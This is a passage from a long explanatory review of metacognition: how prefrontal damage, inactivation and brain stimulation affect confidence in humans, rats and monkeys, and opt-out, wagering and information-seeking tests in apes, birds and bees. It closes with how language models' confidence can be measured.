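| Fleming, Ryu and colleagues | Surgery for tumours or epilepsy, on average 2.2 years earlier | Confidence ratings for dots and words | About half the normal efficiency for dots, normal for words |
| Lemaitre and colleagues | Surgery for slow-growing tumours | Confidence ratings for perceptual decisions | Normal |
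| Philippi and colleagues | Encephalitis about 30 years earlier | Interview about his own mind, with other tests of self-awareness | Largely intact |

R's case conflicts less with the dot results than it seems to. The researchers assessed his metacognition in an interview, and someone might describe his strengths and weaknesses sensibly even if his confidence in single decisions barely indicated whether they were correct. His damage was also centred on the midline, whereas most evidence links confidence in perceptual decisions to the outer side of the anterior prefrontal cortex. His case is better evidence against the idea that all self-awareness depends on the insula or the cingulate, although small parts of both survived on the left.

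The results of Lemaitre and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the loss on the dot task. Patients in both studies rated their confidence in perceptual decisions, and both groups had damage mainly on the right. The size of the injury can't explain the difference either, because PR had lost about twice as much tissue as the average patient studied by Fleming, Ryu and colleagues.

Science Trends explains this by the type of tumour. All ten patients had low-grade gliomas, which grow slowly. As such a tumour spreads, other circuits can gradually take over the work of the invaded tissue, so the region may be doing little by the time a surgeon removes it. People with these tumours have even kept their language after surgeons removed Broca's area. The patients with poor confidence had not had strokes, which give the brain no time to adapt beforehand. They too had tumours or epilepsy, which can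 develop over years, so the two groups may differ only in how much time their brains had to adapt. Comparing patients with fast and slow tumours in the same place would test this explanation.

The small number of patients is another possible explanation. A study comparing nine patients with 19 healthy people, with scores that varied as much as they did in the dot task, would detect a true loss as large as the one on dots about nine times in ten. It would detect a true loss half that size only about a third of the time. Early findings from small groups tend to exaggerate an effect, so a moderate loss could easily have gone undetected in the tumour patients.

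*Self-Referential Processing and Resting-State Functional MRI Connectivity of Cortical Midline Structures* also reports that people with gliomas kept their metacognitive abilities despite significant cognitive impairment. However, its participants judged whether personality traits described them and later tried to recall the traits. They could do this well and still be poor at judging whether a particular answer was right.

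PR is still a counterexample to the strict claim that nobody can judge perceptual decisions without an anterior prefrontal cortex, but his case doesn't show that the region played no part before his tumour. Several circuits may have been doing the same job all along, so that losing one would never have mattered much. Alternatively, other circuits may have taken over as the tumour grew, in which case a sudden loss would have impaired his confidence judgements at first. Experiments that switch off a region for an hour or two can distinguish these possibilities because the brain has almost no time to reorganise.

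### Rats that no longer wait according to confidence

*Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence* (Lak, Costa and colleagues, 2014) describes such an experiment with rats. Each rat sniffed a mixture of two odours and went to the left or right port to indicate which was stronger. Water arrived after an unpredictable delay of half a second to eight seconds if the choice was correct, and never if it was wrong. The rat could give up at any moment and start again. The researchers also withheld the water after 10 to 15% of correct choices to measure how long rats would wait when they were right.

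A rat that is sure of its choice should wait longer, and the best waiting time follows from a short calculation. Let C be the probability that the choice was correct, and let τ be the average delay before water arrives after a correct choice. For simplicity, the calculation ignores the shortest and longest delays that the experiment allowed. After waiting for a time t without water, the rat should expect water at a rate of

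r(t) = (C/τ) exp(−t/τ) / [1 − C + C exp(−t/τ)].

The rate falls as time passes, because a long wait without water is itself evidence that the choice was wrong. The rat should leave when the rate drops to k, the average rate at which it could earn water by starting new trials. Setting r(t) equal to k and solving for t gives

best waiting time = τ × [ln(C/(1 − C)) + ln((1 − kτ)/(kτ))].

The first term in the brackets is the log-odds that the choice was correct, and the second is the same on every trial. If τ is 1.5 seconds and kτ is 0.2, a rat that is 90% sure should wait 5.4 seconds, and one that is 60% sure should wait 2.7 seconds.

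The behaviour of ten rats fitted this model well. Lak and colleagues then used a drug to silence the orbitofrontal cortex in four of them. The rats chose as accurately as before and waited just as long on average, but their waiting times predicted less accurately whether they had chosen correctly. They gave up sooner after correct choices and waited longer after errors. A general loss of patience or interest in the reward would have shortened both waits.

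The effect also depended on where the drug went. In three other rats, it went to one side of the orbitofrontal cortex and changed neither choices nor waiting. In two more, it also reached a nearby region that processes smell, and those rats chose less accurately. These groups are tiny, but they make it unlikely that just any disturbance in that part of the brain would have had the same effect.

In rats, at least for this behaviour, other circuits could not immediately take over when the orbitofrontal cortex was silenced. If they routinely did the same job, silencing it should have had little effect.

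### Monkeys with a different critical region

Damage to the orbitofrontal cortex had no such effect in monkeys. *Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) compared three monkeys without most of this region, three without the upper part of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, and seven healthy monkeys. A red cross appeared on a screen and vanished. After a delay, two crosses appeared, and the monkey had to touch the one in the original place. One version of the task varied the delay from 1 to 16 seconds, and the other varied the distance between the crosses from 5 to 23 centimetres.

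The monkeys could not report their confidence, so Kwok and colleagues treated fast responses as confident and slow ones as unsure. All three groups remembered the positions equally well. When the distance varied, fast responses were more accurate than slow ones in the healthy monkeys and in those with orbitofrontal damage, but not in those with dorsolateral damage. When the delay varied, the groups did not differ.

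This is another split between tasks, but the evidence for it is weaker than in human patients. The test of whether damage affected the two versions differently was not significant (p = 0.080). The measure was also weak for the version with the deficit. Kwok and colleagues compared each monkey's score with 1,000 scores from randomly shuffled data, and by one measure, only two of the six healthy monkeys in that version scored higher than 95% of them.

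Response time is also a doubtful measure of confidence. A monkey may respond slowly because the decision takes longer, without monitoring how the decision went. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* reports that in rats, waiting time after a choice reflected confidence much more accurately than reaction time did. The damage in monkeys may therefore have changed how quickly they decided rather than how well they judged their decisions.

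The two experiments probably point to different regions partly because they measured different behaviour. A rat that waits for water must turn confidence into a prediction about a reward, and many studies link the orbitofrontal cortex with predicting rewards. The monkeys' response times required no such prediction. Their task was also about places, and Kwok and colleagues note that the parietal areas that process space connect more strongly with the upper prefrontal cortex than with the lower part.

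Recovery time could also explain the difference. The monkeys did the task an average of 22 months after surgery, while the rats did theirs with the drug still active. Removing a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex may disturb its confidence at first, until other circuits adapt. The surgery did have some lasting effect, since the same monkeys did very badly at a card-sorting task with changing rules. Species differences may also matter, because a region with the same name may do different jobs in rats and monkeys.

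Temporary inactivation has revealed finer divisions in monkeys. In two earlier studies that Kwok and colleagues describe, monkeys bet on their memory for objects. Silencing one area disrupted bets on objects they had seen some time before, and silencing another disrupted bets on more recent ones. A third area, at the very front, mattered for knowing that they had never seen an object. This last result suggests caution about the human patients with normal confidence in their memories, because they had at least six months to recover from surgery. Fleming, Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that an early loss might have disappeared by then.

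### A lower opinion of every answer

A brain region can influence confidence without affecting how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lak and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys could decline a difficult choice and take a smaller, certain reward. When researchers silenced the pulvinar, part of the thalamus, the monkeys declined more often but categorised what they saw just as well. They may have become less sure of everything, or just less attentive or less willing to take risks. None of these changes would make their confidence less informative.

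The perfect self-rater from the earlier example gets 75% of answers right and is sure of 80% of the right ones and 55% of the wrong ones. If this person becomes stricter about what counts as "sure", those last two figures might fall to 60% and 28%. Average confidence drops sharply, but sensitivity stays the same because only the threshold has moved. If the person is instead sure of 75% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, average confidence stays at its original level, with the person sure of 74% of all answers, but being sure is now only weakly related to being right. The patients of Fleming, Ryu and colleagues had this second problem, a loss of sensitivity.

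In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, Mattes and Soutschek (2025) passed a weak current through the scalps of 35 people to excite the upper part of the prefrontal cortex near the midline. Confidence in a dot task fell slightly, while accuracy and speed did not change detectably. Metacognitive efficiency was 0.53 with the current and 0.44 without it, but the difference was not significant.

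The study provides only weak evidence that sensitivity was unaffected. Each person made 96 choices in each condition, and Rahnev's reliability tests suggest that the efficiency ratio is very noisy with so few choices. The researchers also didn't ask people whether they could feel the current, so they can't rule out an effect of the sensation itself.

The healthy young people with an efficiency of 0.44 were receiving almost no brain stimulation, yet they scored about the same as the prefrontal patients did in a very similar task. Time limits, difficulty and the number of trials can all affect the ratio, so a low score is evidence of damage only if it is lower than that of healthy people in the same experiment.

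In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence*, Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2025) aimed a stronger current at the left orbitofrontal cortex of 20 people. Accuracy stayed at about 70%, but average confidence rose by about 6% and meta-d′ fell from 0.93 to 0.72. Like the rats, the participants chose as well as before, but their confidence was less informative.

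The evidence for lower sensitivity was barely significant (p = 0.048), and Saccenti and colleagues acknowledge that the study had low statistical power. It is also uncertain which brain regions the current affected. The electrodes were five centimetres square and sat on the forehead over the two frontal poles, so the current may well have affected the anterior prefrontal cortex too.

Regions outside the frontal lobes can also shift average confidence. The 2026 article *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation* describes an experiment with 88 people in which a cue about what to expect raised or lowered confidence. Magnetic stimulation of the right parietal cortex reduced this shift without affecting sensitivity.

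### Two prefrontal regions and a dispute over replication

In an experiment by Shekhar and Rahnev, magnetic pulses over the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex lowered people's confidence, whereas pulses over the anterior prefrontal cortex changed how well confidence tracked accuracy without changing average confidence. Shekhar and Rahnev proposed that the dorsolateral region reads out the strength of the evidence and passes it to the anterior region, which makes the final judgement.

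Mattes and Soutschek think the wider literature broadly fits this division, in which the upper and outer (dorsolateral) prefrontal regions represent the level of confidence and the anterior region combines it with information about performance. But they also cite several experiments that fit less well, in which dorsolateral stimulation altered sensitivity.

The best-known of those experiments, by Rounis and colleagues in 2010, is also the most disputed. It found that magnetic stimulation of the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made visual confidence less informative but did not change accuracy. The laboratory that published *Response to Ruby et al* tried to repeat the result and found no reliable effect. Members of the original team then criticised the attempt.

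The direction of the effect has also varied. *Perceptual metacognition of human faces is causally supported* reports that stimulation intended to suppress a nearby region made people's confidence more informative. Shekhar and Rahnev's pulses also improved sensitivity when aimed at the anterior region. This is hard to explain if the region is simply a monitor and the pulses switch it off. The region might normally mix other considerations into confidence, such as tiredness or how the last few trials went, which could make confidence a worse guide to whether the current answer is right. Or the pulses may sometimes excite tissue that researchers mean to suppress. Either way, stimulation provides better evidence that a region influences confidence than it does about what the region contributes.

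The timing of the judgement may matter too. In *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information*, people predicted whether they would get a perceptual decision right. Stimulating the outer part of the anterior prefrontal cortex changed these predictions and led people to take on decisions that they then got wrong. The paper suggests that judgements made after a decision depend more on the frontal pole. However, *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments*, a 2026 article, concludes that nobody has yet established a clear division in the brain between the two kinds of judgement.

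### Computing, reading out or adjusting

The prefrontal cortex could contribute to confidence in at least three ways. It might compute confidence by estimating how likely a choice is to be right. It might read out an estimate made by other regions and pass it on for use in speech or action. Or it might adjust the estimate before the person reports it, for example by making them more cautious when mistakes have serious consequences.

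Adjustment alone can't explain the results from patients and rats, because it would shift average confidence. Their average confidence was normal, but their confidence was less informative. Adjustment is a plausible explanation for the effect of the current in Mattes and Soutschek's experiment, so some prefrontal regions may mainly set the level of confidence while others keep it accurate.

It is much harder to tell whether the damaged region computes confidence or reads it out from other regions, because losing either function would make confidence less informative. Lak and colleagues think that the regions that make a perceptual decision probably compute confidence at the same time and relay it to the orbitofrontal cortex. In monkeys, some parietal neurons that represent a decision also carry a signal of confidence in it. *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal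 Cortex*, by Masset, Ott and colleagues, reports that orbitofrontal neurons represent confidence regardless of which sense supplied the evidence and what the animal does with it. We would expect such signals in a region that collects estimates from elsewhere. *The neurological implications of metacognition*, a 2026 review, also cites recent work in which the frontal lobe reads out information about performance from the regions that do the task.

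Readout could also explain the split between dots and words. If each kind of decision has its own confidence estimate, damage can cut off one and spare another. But the same split could arise if the anterior prefrontal cortex computes confidence for visual decisions and another region computes it for memories.

The prefrontal cortex may also do more than "read out" information. In a second-order model, a monitor has to combine its own signal with a record of the action, which is a computation even if both inputs come from elsewhere. The anterior prefrontal cortex could do this for visual decisions, at least in people whose brains have not reorganised around a tumour.

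On balance, the evidence suggests that other regions supply most of the information about whether a choice was right, and that parts of the prefrontal cortex combine it, pass it on and set the level of confidence. A direct test would be to silence the prefrontal cortex while recording from the regions that make the decision. If signals in those regions still distinguished right choices from wrong ones after the animal's behaviour had stopped doing so, the prefrontal cortex would be reading out confidence computed elsewhere. If the signals also lost the distinction, the prefrontal cortex would be helping to compute confidence.

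## Self-monitoring in animals with different brains

Damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex can make people's confidence a poorer guide to whether they are right, but this evidence applies only to brains that rely on those parts. Birds lack the six-layered neocortex that covers most of the human brain, and bees have no cortex at all. If these animals can judge when they are likely to be wrong, self-monitoring does not require one particular anatomy. This is hard to test because they cannot rate their confidence on a numerical scale.

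### Three tests without words

The oldest test lets an animal skip difficult trials. *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes the first such study, from 1995. A dolphin learned to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. It made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 hertz. The researchers then added a third paddle that replaced the current trial with an easy one. The dolphin rarely pressed it after very low tones and pressed it most often after tones close to 2,100 hertz.

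A dolphin that felt unsure would behave this way, but so would one that had learned, without monitoring its own state, that tones in a certain range seldom bring a reward. A transfer test can separate the two explanations. If the researchers moved the whole task up to 3,100 hertz, a dolphin that monitors its uncertainty should decline the new hard trials at once, while one that relies on a rule about particular tones would have to learn a new rule.

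Researchers also compare trials an animal chose to take with trials it was forced to take. An animal that declines when it is unsure should get more of its chosen trials right, but the comparison has to be between trials of equal difficulty. Suppose an animal gets 90% of easy trials and 60% of hard ones right, averaging 75% when it can't decline. If it declines 60% of the hard trials and 20% of the easy ones, based only on the stimulus, it will get 80% of its chosen trials right because a larger share of them are easy.

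Declining also has to be worth the animal's while. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward worth V, an error earns nothing and declining earns a smaller reward worth v. The animal should then take the test whenever

P(correct) > v/V.

When an animal chooses between two options, its confidence in its best guess never falls below 0.5. If it values the larger reward three times as much as the smaller one, it should decline only when its confidence is below v/V, which is 0.33. It should therefore never decline, even when it knows that it is guessing. An animal that doesn't opt out may prefer risk and still have normal self-monitoring.

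In wagering tests, animals judge their answer after giving it. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace in which rhesus monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After touching a picture, the monkeys chose between two icons. One brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, and the other always brought a small reward. The monkeys chose the risky icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

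A simpler explanation for wagering is that a monkey could have learned to bet low whenever it was slow to answer, since wrong answers usually take longer. The monkeys carried their betting over from visual judgements to memory tests, so they weren't just following a rule about particular pictures. They could still have been using slowness, because errors are slow in both tasks. Hampton calls cues of this kind public, since an observer who timed the answers could use them equally well. Private cues, such as the strength of a memory, are available only to the animal itself, so using them would amount to privileged access.

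In the third kind of test, the animal can look for information it lacks. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in full view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before it chooses one. If it knows what it has and hasn't seen, it should look mainly when the screen was up.

This test needs little training, so the animal has few chances to learn a rule from past rewards. But competition between reaching and looking could also explain the results. An ape that saw the food go in reaches for it immediately, whereas an ape that didn't has no particular place to reach, so it may look around by default. If so, better food should strengthen the urge to reach and reduce looking. When the psychologist Josep Call offered apes a more attractive reward, they instead did more unnecessary looking. Subias, Katsu and Yamada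 (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, count this against the explanation but warn that apes may just enjoy seeing good food.

### Declining before the test appears

Hampton's own 2001 experiment rules out more of these explanations than most experiments do. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then chose whether to take a memory test. The test pictures appeared only if it accepted, and it then had to pick the original from among them. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining earned a less attractive one. On some trials the monkey could not decline.

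The monkey chose before seeing the test pictures, so it could not react to its own hesitation over them, and no urge to touch one of them could compete with declining. The pictures changed daily, so the monkeys could not learn which ones were difficult. The monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they had to take it. They declined more often after long delays. When Hampton occasionally left out the first picture, so that there was nothing to remember, they declined nearly every time.

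Hampton concludes by elimination that the monkeys probably consulted their own memory when deciding whether to decline. Alternatively, they may have declined whenever they noticed that they were drowsy or distracted, but that would explain why they declined when there was no picture only if their alertness depended on having just seen one. Hampton's conclusion is tentative because nobody can list every alternative.

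A monkey can pass even this test with first-order confidence alone, because it needs only a signal of how strong its memory is and a habit of declining when that signal is weak. Subias and colleagues describe a related objection from the psychologist Josef Perner, that being in a state differs from knowing that one is in it. A weak memory could cause a monkey to decline even if the monkey does not represent the memory as weak.

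### Monkeys and apes

The evidence for self-monitoring is stronger in rhesus macaques than in any other nonhuman primate because they have passed several kinds of well-controlled test. In *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018) showed macaques five pictures in a row and then asked which of two had come first. The monkeys were less accurate when the two had appeared close together in the sequence, and they avoided those tests more often.

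Subias and colleagues also describe a monkey that continued to decline appropriately when researchers disrupted its memory with magnetic pulses, so it can't have relied only on external cues. In another experiment, the contrast of a picture changed macaques' confidence but not their accuracy. Humans make similar mistakes, and this one is hard to explain as a rule learned from rewards, since contrast did not predict success.

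Capuchin monkeys do much worse than macaques. In one experiment, they had to classify boxes by how densely dots filled them. They readily learned to press a key for "intermediate" boxes, but they rarely used the same kind of key when it meant "uncertain". This suggests that macaques who use an opt-out key are not just labelling a middle category. In the tubes test, capuchins looked into transparent tubes and even into bent tubes that could never show them the food. However, capuchins tolerate risk unusually well, and they opted out more when researchers changed the payoffs, as the inequality above predicts.

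Capuchins did better in a task that required them to walk to another room before the food for a correct answer arrived there. Their movements reflected whether they had answered correctly, although less precisely than those of chimpanzees in a similar test. The chimpanzees, without having had any feedback, set off for the dispenser more often after correct answers than after errors.

In the tubes test, all the great apes look more often when they have not seen where the food went, and less often if they have heard it rattle in a tube. When looking takes more effort, they cut back mainly on looks that they don't need. They do less well when they must decide whether to opt out of a memory test before it begins. In experiments with orangutans and gorillas, only one animal of each species did this appropriately. The only published study of lemurs found no sign of self-monitoring, but the lemurs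 may not have understood that some of the tubes were transparent.

### Rats, pigeons and the crow family

In a 2007 experiment by Foote and Crystal, rats heard a sound and could then decline a test in which they had to classify it by duration. They declined more often when the duration was hard to classify. Hampton points out that the experiment had no transfer test, so the rats might have learned to decline after sounds of medium length. Better evidence comes from the rats that waited longer for water when their choice was more likely to be right, an ability that weakened when researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex.

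The results for pigeons are mixed. Several early experiments found no convincing self-monitoring, including those in which the birds had to judge their memory before seeing a test. In a 2011 study by Nakamura and colleagues, birds judged their visual decisions after making them, and five of six pigeons and two of three bantam chickens extended these judgements to new stimuli at least once. Large-billed crows, which have a much greater reputation for intelligence, could judge their memory after a test but not before it, the same split as in pigeons. A bird that has already answered can use its own hesitation as a cue, so we would expect this split if the birds relied on public cues.

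In *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025) tested seven jays, which also belong to the crow family. An experimenter hid a bird's favourite food under one of two red cups, then shuffled the cups either once or three to four times. A blue cup to one side always held the bird's second-favourite food. The jay could lift only one cup.

Three of the jays took the blue cup on 71 to 75% of the hard trials. When they tried a red cup instead, they were right at least 80% of the time. The other four took the blue cup on 14 to 43% of the hard trials and found the favourite food on only 34 to 64% of the rest. The paper treats a bird as opting out only if it took the blue cup on significantly more than half of the hard trials. This threshold is strict, since a bird choosing at random would take the blue cup a third of the time. All seven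 took it more often on hard trials than on easy ones, although for a jay named Godot the rise was only from 11.5% to 13.6%.

Loconsole and colleagues argue that the three successful jays were not just following a rule such as "take the blue cup after many shuffles". With that rule, they should have opted out consistently and done no better than chance when they tried a red cup. But every trial offered the blue cup, so nobody knows how well the same birds would have done if forced to choose a red one. They might simply have been better at following the cups. Each also tried a red cup on only about 11 to 15 hard trials. All three cups were in view when the jay chose, so a jay with only a weak urge to lift a red cup could have taken the blue one by default.

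North American scrub-jays seem to know which information will be useful. Scientific American describes an experiment in which two people hid food at the same time, so a jay had to decide which one to watch. One person had four open cups, and the other had only one, so the food had to go there. The jays spent more time watching the person with four. This result is suggestive, but the jays may also have found four open cups more interesting to watch than one.

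### Honeybees

Perry and Barron (2012), in *Honey bees avoiding decisions*, trained free-flying bees to choose between a target above a black bar, which held sugar water, and one below it, which held a bitter liquid. The task was harder when the target was closer to the bar's height. Bees could also leave through an exit and start a new trial.

Of 33 bees, 23 learned the task, and 10 of these learned to use the exit and kept coming back for at least 50 trials. Perry and Barron then gave the 10 bees a new, simpler task, and four used the exit there too. As a group, these four left hard trials more often than easy ones and chose more accurately when the exit was open than when it was closed. Perry and Barron's full study, published in 2013, likewise reported that bees opted out more on hard trials and could transfer the habit to a new task.

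Four bees out of 33 is a small and selected group, but it is enough to show that some bees can do this. It is unclear whether they do it by monitoring their uncertainty. In The Conversation's *What bees don't know can help them*, Perry explains that the bees may have learned that hard trials bring the bitter liquid more often and that leaving avoids it. He doubts that this explanation is simpler, because the bees would still have to tell hard trials from easy ones and weigh them differently. A bee could also treat a slow decision as a sign of doubt, since in *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions*, bees that accepted a stimulus quickly tended to have more reliable evidence.

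The transfer result is evidence against the bees using a rule about the original shapes. It is weaker evidence against a rule based on how slowly they decide, since difficult decisions are slow in any task. Humans also judge their confidence partly by such cues, so it would be unfair to require animals to do without them. But a bee that uses only its own hesitation could pass the test with a very simple mechanism.

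### How large and how consistent the effects are

*Uncertainty monitoring and information seeking in non-primate animals*, a 2023 meta-analysis, combined 11 papers on opting out in rats, pigeons, large-billed crows and bees. On average, the animals declined the hardest trials more often than the easiest, by 30 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 44). They were only 6 points more accurate on trials they chose than on trials they were forced to take (interval 3 to 9).

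The larger effect, that animals decline more hard trials, is weaker evidence of self-monitoring, because an animal that has learned which stimuli are rarely rewarded will do this whether or not it monitors itself. The accuracy gain is closer to what self-monitoring would produce, but it is about as small as the gain in the worked example, where the animal had no self-monitoring. The meta-analysis averaged the gain across levels of difficulty, which should reduce this problem, but a rat that was distracted on some trials could still gain a few points by declining those trials.

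By the usual measure, more than 90% of the variation in results also reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, and species did not account for it. The meta-analysis found no significant correlation between any score and brain weight, number of neurons, or brain size relative to the body. This is weak evidence against scale, because the data covered only four species. If each species counts once, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so even a strong effect of neuron number could have gone unnoticed.

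The same paper collected results from tests of information seeking with 123 animals. All the ravens passed, as did 85% of scrub-jays, 82% of rats, 64% of pigeons, 38% of dogs and none of the horses. An animal passed if it succeeded at least once. This standard is generous, because an animal that does the right thing by accident on 40% of trials has a 78% chance of at least one success in three attempts. The tests also differed. Horses and some of the dogs had to move or look behind something to find a cue, whereas rats and most pigeons took a simpler version, choosing between a stimulus that gave information and one that didn't.

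### Many neurons in a small forebrain

Judging by brain weight badly underestimates how many neurons birds have. The relevant part of the forebrain is the pallium, which in mammals is mostly cerebral cortex with six layers, while in birds most of its neurons form clusters. Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) counted the neurons in 28 bird species and found that parrots and songbirds, including crows, pack them very densely. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a capuchin's about 52, but each animal has a little over a billion pallial neurons.

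The table compares these counts with the behavioural evidence. The figures for mammals come from earlier work by Herculano-Houzel and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons in the pallium | Evidence of self-monitoring | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhesus macaque | 1.7 billion | Declines memory tests before seeing them | Long training |
| Capuchin | 1.1 billion | Seldom opts out, but moves according to its accuracy | High tolerance of risk |
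| Eurasian jay | 530 million | 3 of 7 opted out on most hard trials | No forced trials |
| Pigeon | 70 million | 5 of 6 transferred judgements made after a choice | Failures when judging in advance |
| Rat | 30 million | Declines tests in advance and waits longer for water after correct choices | No transfer test for declining |
| Honeybee | No pallium; about 1 million in the whole brain | 4 of 10 transferred opting out | Small, selected group |

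Among these animals, those with more neurons are not always better at monitoring themselves. Capuchins have more than 30 times as many cortical neurons as rats but seldom opt out, while rats do so readily. This is a reason to doubt that scale alone produces self-monitoring. It doesn't show that scale is unhelpful, because the tests differed and some of the rats' success may not involve self-monitoring.

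Birds also have an area towards the back of the forebrain, the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), that performs many of the functions of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. Like the prefrontal cortex, it receives processed information from all the senses, sends signals to areas that control movement and has a dense supply of dopamine. Pigeons with damage there have trouble holding information in mind and changing their responses when the rules change. In crows, some NCL neurons stay active while the bird remembers something, and others respond according to the rule it is following.

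In 2020, Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert recorded from the NCL while crows reported whether they had seen a faint light. Early activity followed the brightness of the light, while later activity followed the crow's report, even when the crow was wrong. This isn't evidence about confidence, because a crow can report "no light" without assessing how reliable that report is.

The similarities between the NCL and the prefrontal cortex probably evolved independently, as the wings of birds and bats did. The lines that led to birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago, and the two areas lie in different parts of the pallium. But the forebrains of birds and mammals may differ less than they first appear to. In 2020, Stacho and colleagues found that fibres in the sensory areas of pigeons and owls cross at right angles, much like the columns and layers of a mammal's cortex.

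### Four features that clever brains share

Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024), in *Why birds are smart*, use this convergence to ask what complex cognition requires. They propose four features that crows, parrots and clever mammals have in common:

- a large number of neurons in the association areas of the pallium, which combine information from several sources
- an area like the prefrontal cortex
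- a dense supply of dopamine to the association areas
- patterns of activity that can hold information in working memory

The first feature concerns scale, and the other three concern organisation. Separate lines of evolution arrived at all four, so Güntürkün and colleagues suggest that they are hard to replace. If a large forebrain were enough, however it was wired, we would expect distantly related species to have evolved more varied solutions.

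The argument is reasonable, but convergence can have other causes. Birds and mammals inherited dopamine cells, a pallium and the basic chemistry of neurons from their common ancestor. Similar areas may have evolved twice because this shared starting material made that easy, even if other designs would have worked. The proposal also starts from species that succeeded. To show that each feature is necessary, researchers would need animals that have three of the features and lack the fourth.

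Pigeons come close to being such an animal. They have an NCL with plenty of dopamine and neurons that hold information during a delay, but only about a seventh as many pallial neurons as a Eurasian jay. Pigeons and crows both succeeded when they judged their answers afterwards and failed when they had to judge in advance. If self-monitoring required large numbers of neurons, pigeons should have failed where crows succeeded, so on this limited evidence, differences in neuron number don't explain which birds pass. They may still explain why crows do better than pigeons at other tasks, such as planning or using tools, which are closer to what Güntürkün and colleagues have in mind.

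Comparisons between birds and mammals don't include an animal with a great many pallial neurons but no area like the prefrontal cortex, so they can't show what a large number of neurons could achieve without the right organisation. The human cerebellum has many neurons and lacks that kind of organisation, but it is part of a brain that also has a prefrontal cortex.

Bees are a more extreme test because they have no pallium. Their mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that combine information from different senses, also receive dopamine and take part in learning, but they are tiny by comparison. If bees monitor their uncertainty, the ability requires neither a large forebrain nor a prefrontal area. It might still require a particular functional design, since a system can have graded confidence only if it preserves the strength of its evidence. A small circuit in a bee or a large one in a bird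 or monkey could do this.

Convergence is therefore good evidence that graded confidence, at least, does not require one particular anatomical architecture. It does not show whether self-monitoring requires one functional architecture, and it provides no evidence about the more demanding abilities. No opt-out test requires an animal to recognise that it has just made a particular mistake, so a bee that avoids hard trials might still be unable to tell, after choosing, whether it chose correctly.

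### What else differs between species

Differences in training could produce much of the pattern. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* notes that animals typically need many hundreds of opt-out trials before they use the option strategically, so researchers have mostly given apes other tests. Macaques often have extensive experience with computer tasks before an experiment begins. Subias and colleagues suggest this as one reason why most macaques show consistent results while apes differ greatly from one another. Long training might teach an animal to use a signal of uncertainty it already had, or it might teach the animal rules about stimuli.

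An animal's ecology also matters. Jays hide thousands of food items and have to find them again, so knowing which hiding places they remember would save them time and energy. Capuchins may take risks because doing so has benefited them in their natural surroundings. The jays in the experiment also ate freely at other times of day, which could have made some of them more willing to take risks. An animal that takes risks for either reason might be capable of self-monitoring but not use it in the test.

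Dogs have roughly as many cortical neurons as a Eurasian jay has pallial neurons, and far more than a rat, yet fewer than half of the dogs tested for information seeking passed. The likely explanations are that the dogs took a harder test and that dogs may look to people for help instead of searching for themselves. Without accounting for these factors, a comparison of only rats and dogs could suggest that extra neurons make self-monitoring worse.

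Few animal studies correct for first-order performance, so a species may seem to monitor itself better only because it does the task better. The meta-analysis recommends estimating metacognitive efficiency, and researchers can do this with waiting tasks, but most opt-out experiments predate the practice or were too small for it.

A fairer comparison would give pigeons and crows the same training and the same wait-or-wager task, with the difficulty adjusted so that both got about 75% right. If the crows' efficiency were no higher than the pigeons', their extra neurons would not be helping them judge their own decisions. Silencing the NCL in both species while they waited, as in the experiment with rats, would then test the part of the proposal about brain organisation.

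## Whether language models know when they are right

Animals reveal their confidence only through behavior, such as declining a test or waiting for water. With language models, researchers can also ask for a numerical confidence rating and read the probabilities that a model assigns to its words. These measures are easy to collect from both small and large models, so researchers can use them to test fairly directly whether scale improves self-monitoring. But larger models also answer more questions correctly and have learned more about which questions are hard for everyone. Either change can make their confidence look better even if their self-monitoring has not improved.

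### Three measures of confidence

When a model answers a multiple-choice question by writing "B", the probability it assigned to that token is one measure of its confidence. A researcher can also ask the model to state a percentage, or offer it a choice that should depend on its confidence, such as betting on its answer or passing.

These measures can disagree. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.95 and another a probability of 0.55, but states 90% for both when a researcher asks. It can then bet on each answer, winning $1 if it is right and losing $4 if it is wrong. A bet pays on average only if

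P(correct) × 1 > (1 − P(correct)) × 4,

so P(correct) has to be above 0.8. Judging by the token probabilities, the model should bet only on the first answer. Judging by the percentages, it should bet on both. If post-training has made it wary of gambling, it may pass on both. A researcher who collected only the percentages or only the bets would conclude that the model can't tell its strong answer from its weak one, although its token probabilities separate them clearly.

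Token probabilities can be misleading because they apply to words, not facts. A model that is 90% sure the answer is George Washington might split that probability between "Washington" (0.5) and "George Washington" (0.4), and so appear only 50% sure. The percentages that models state are coarse. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reports that in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) more than 78% of the percentages models gave on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on just three round numbers. Models' choices depend on their attitudes to risk as well as their confidence, as do those of capuchin monkeys.

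### Early results and the effect of post-training

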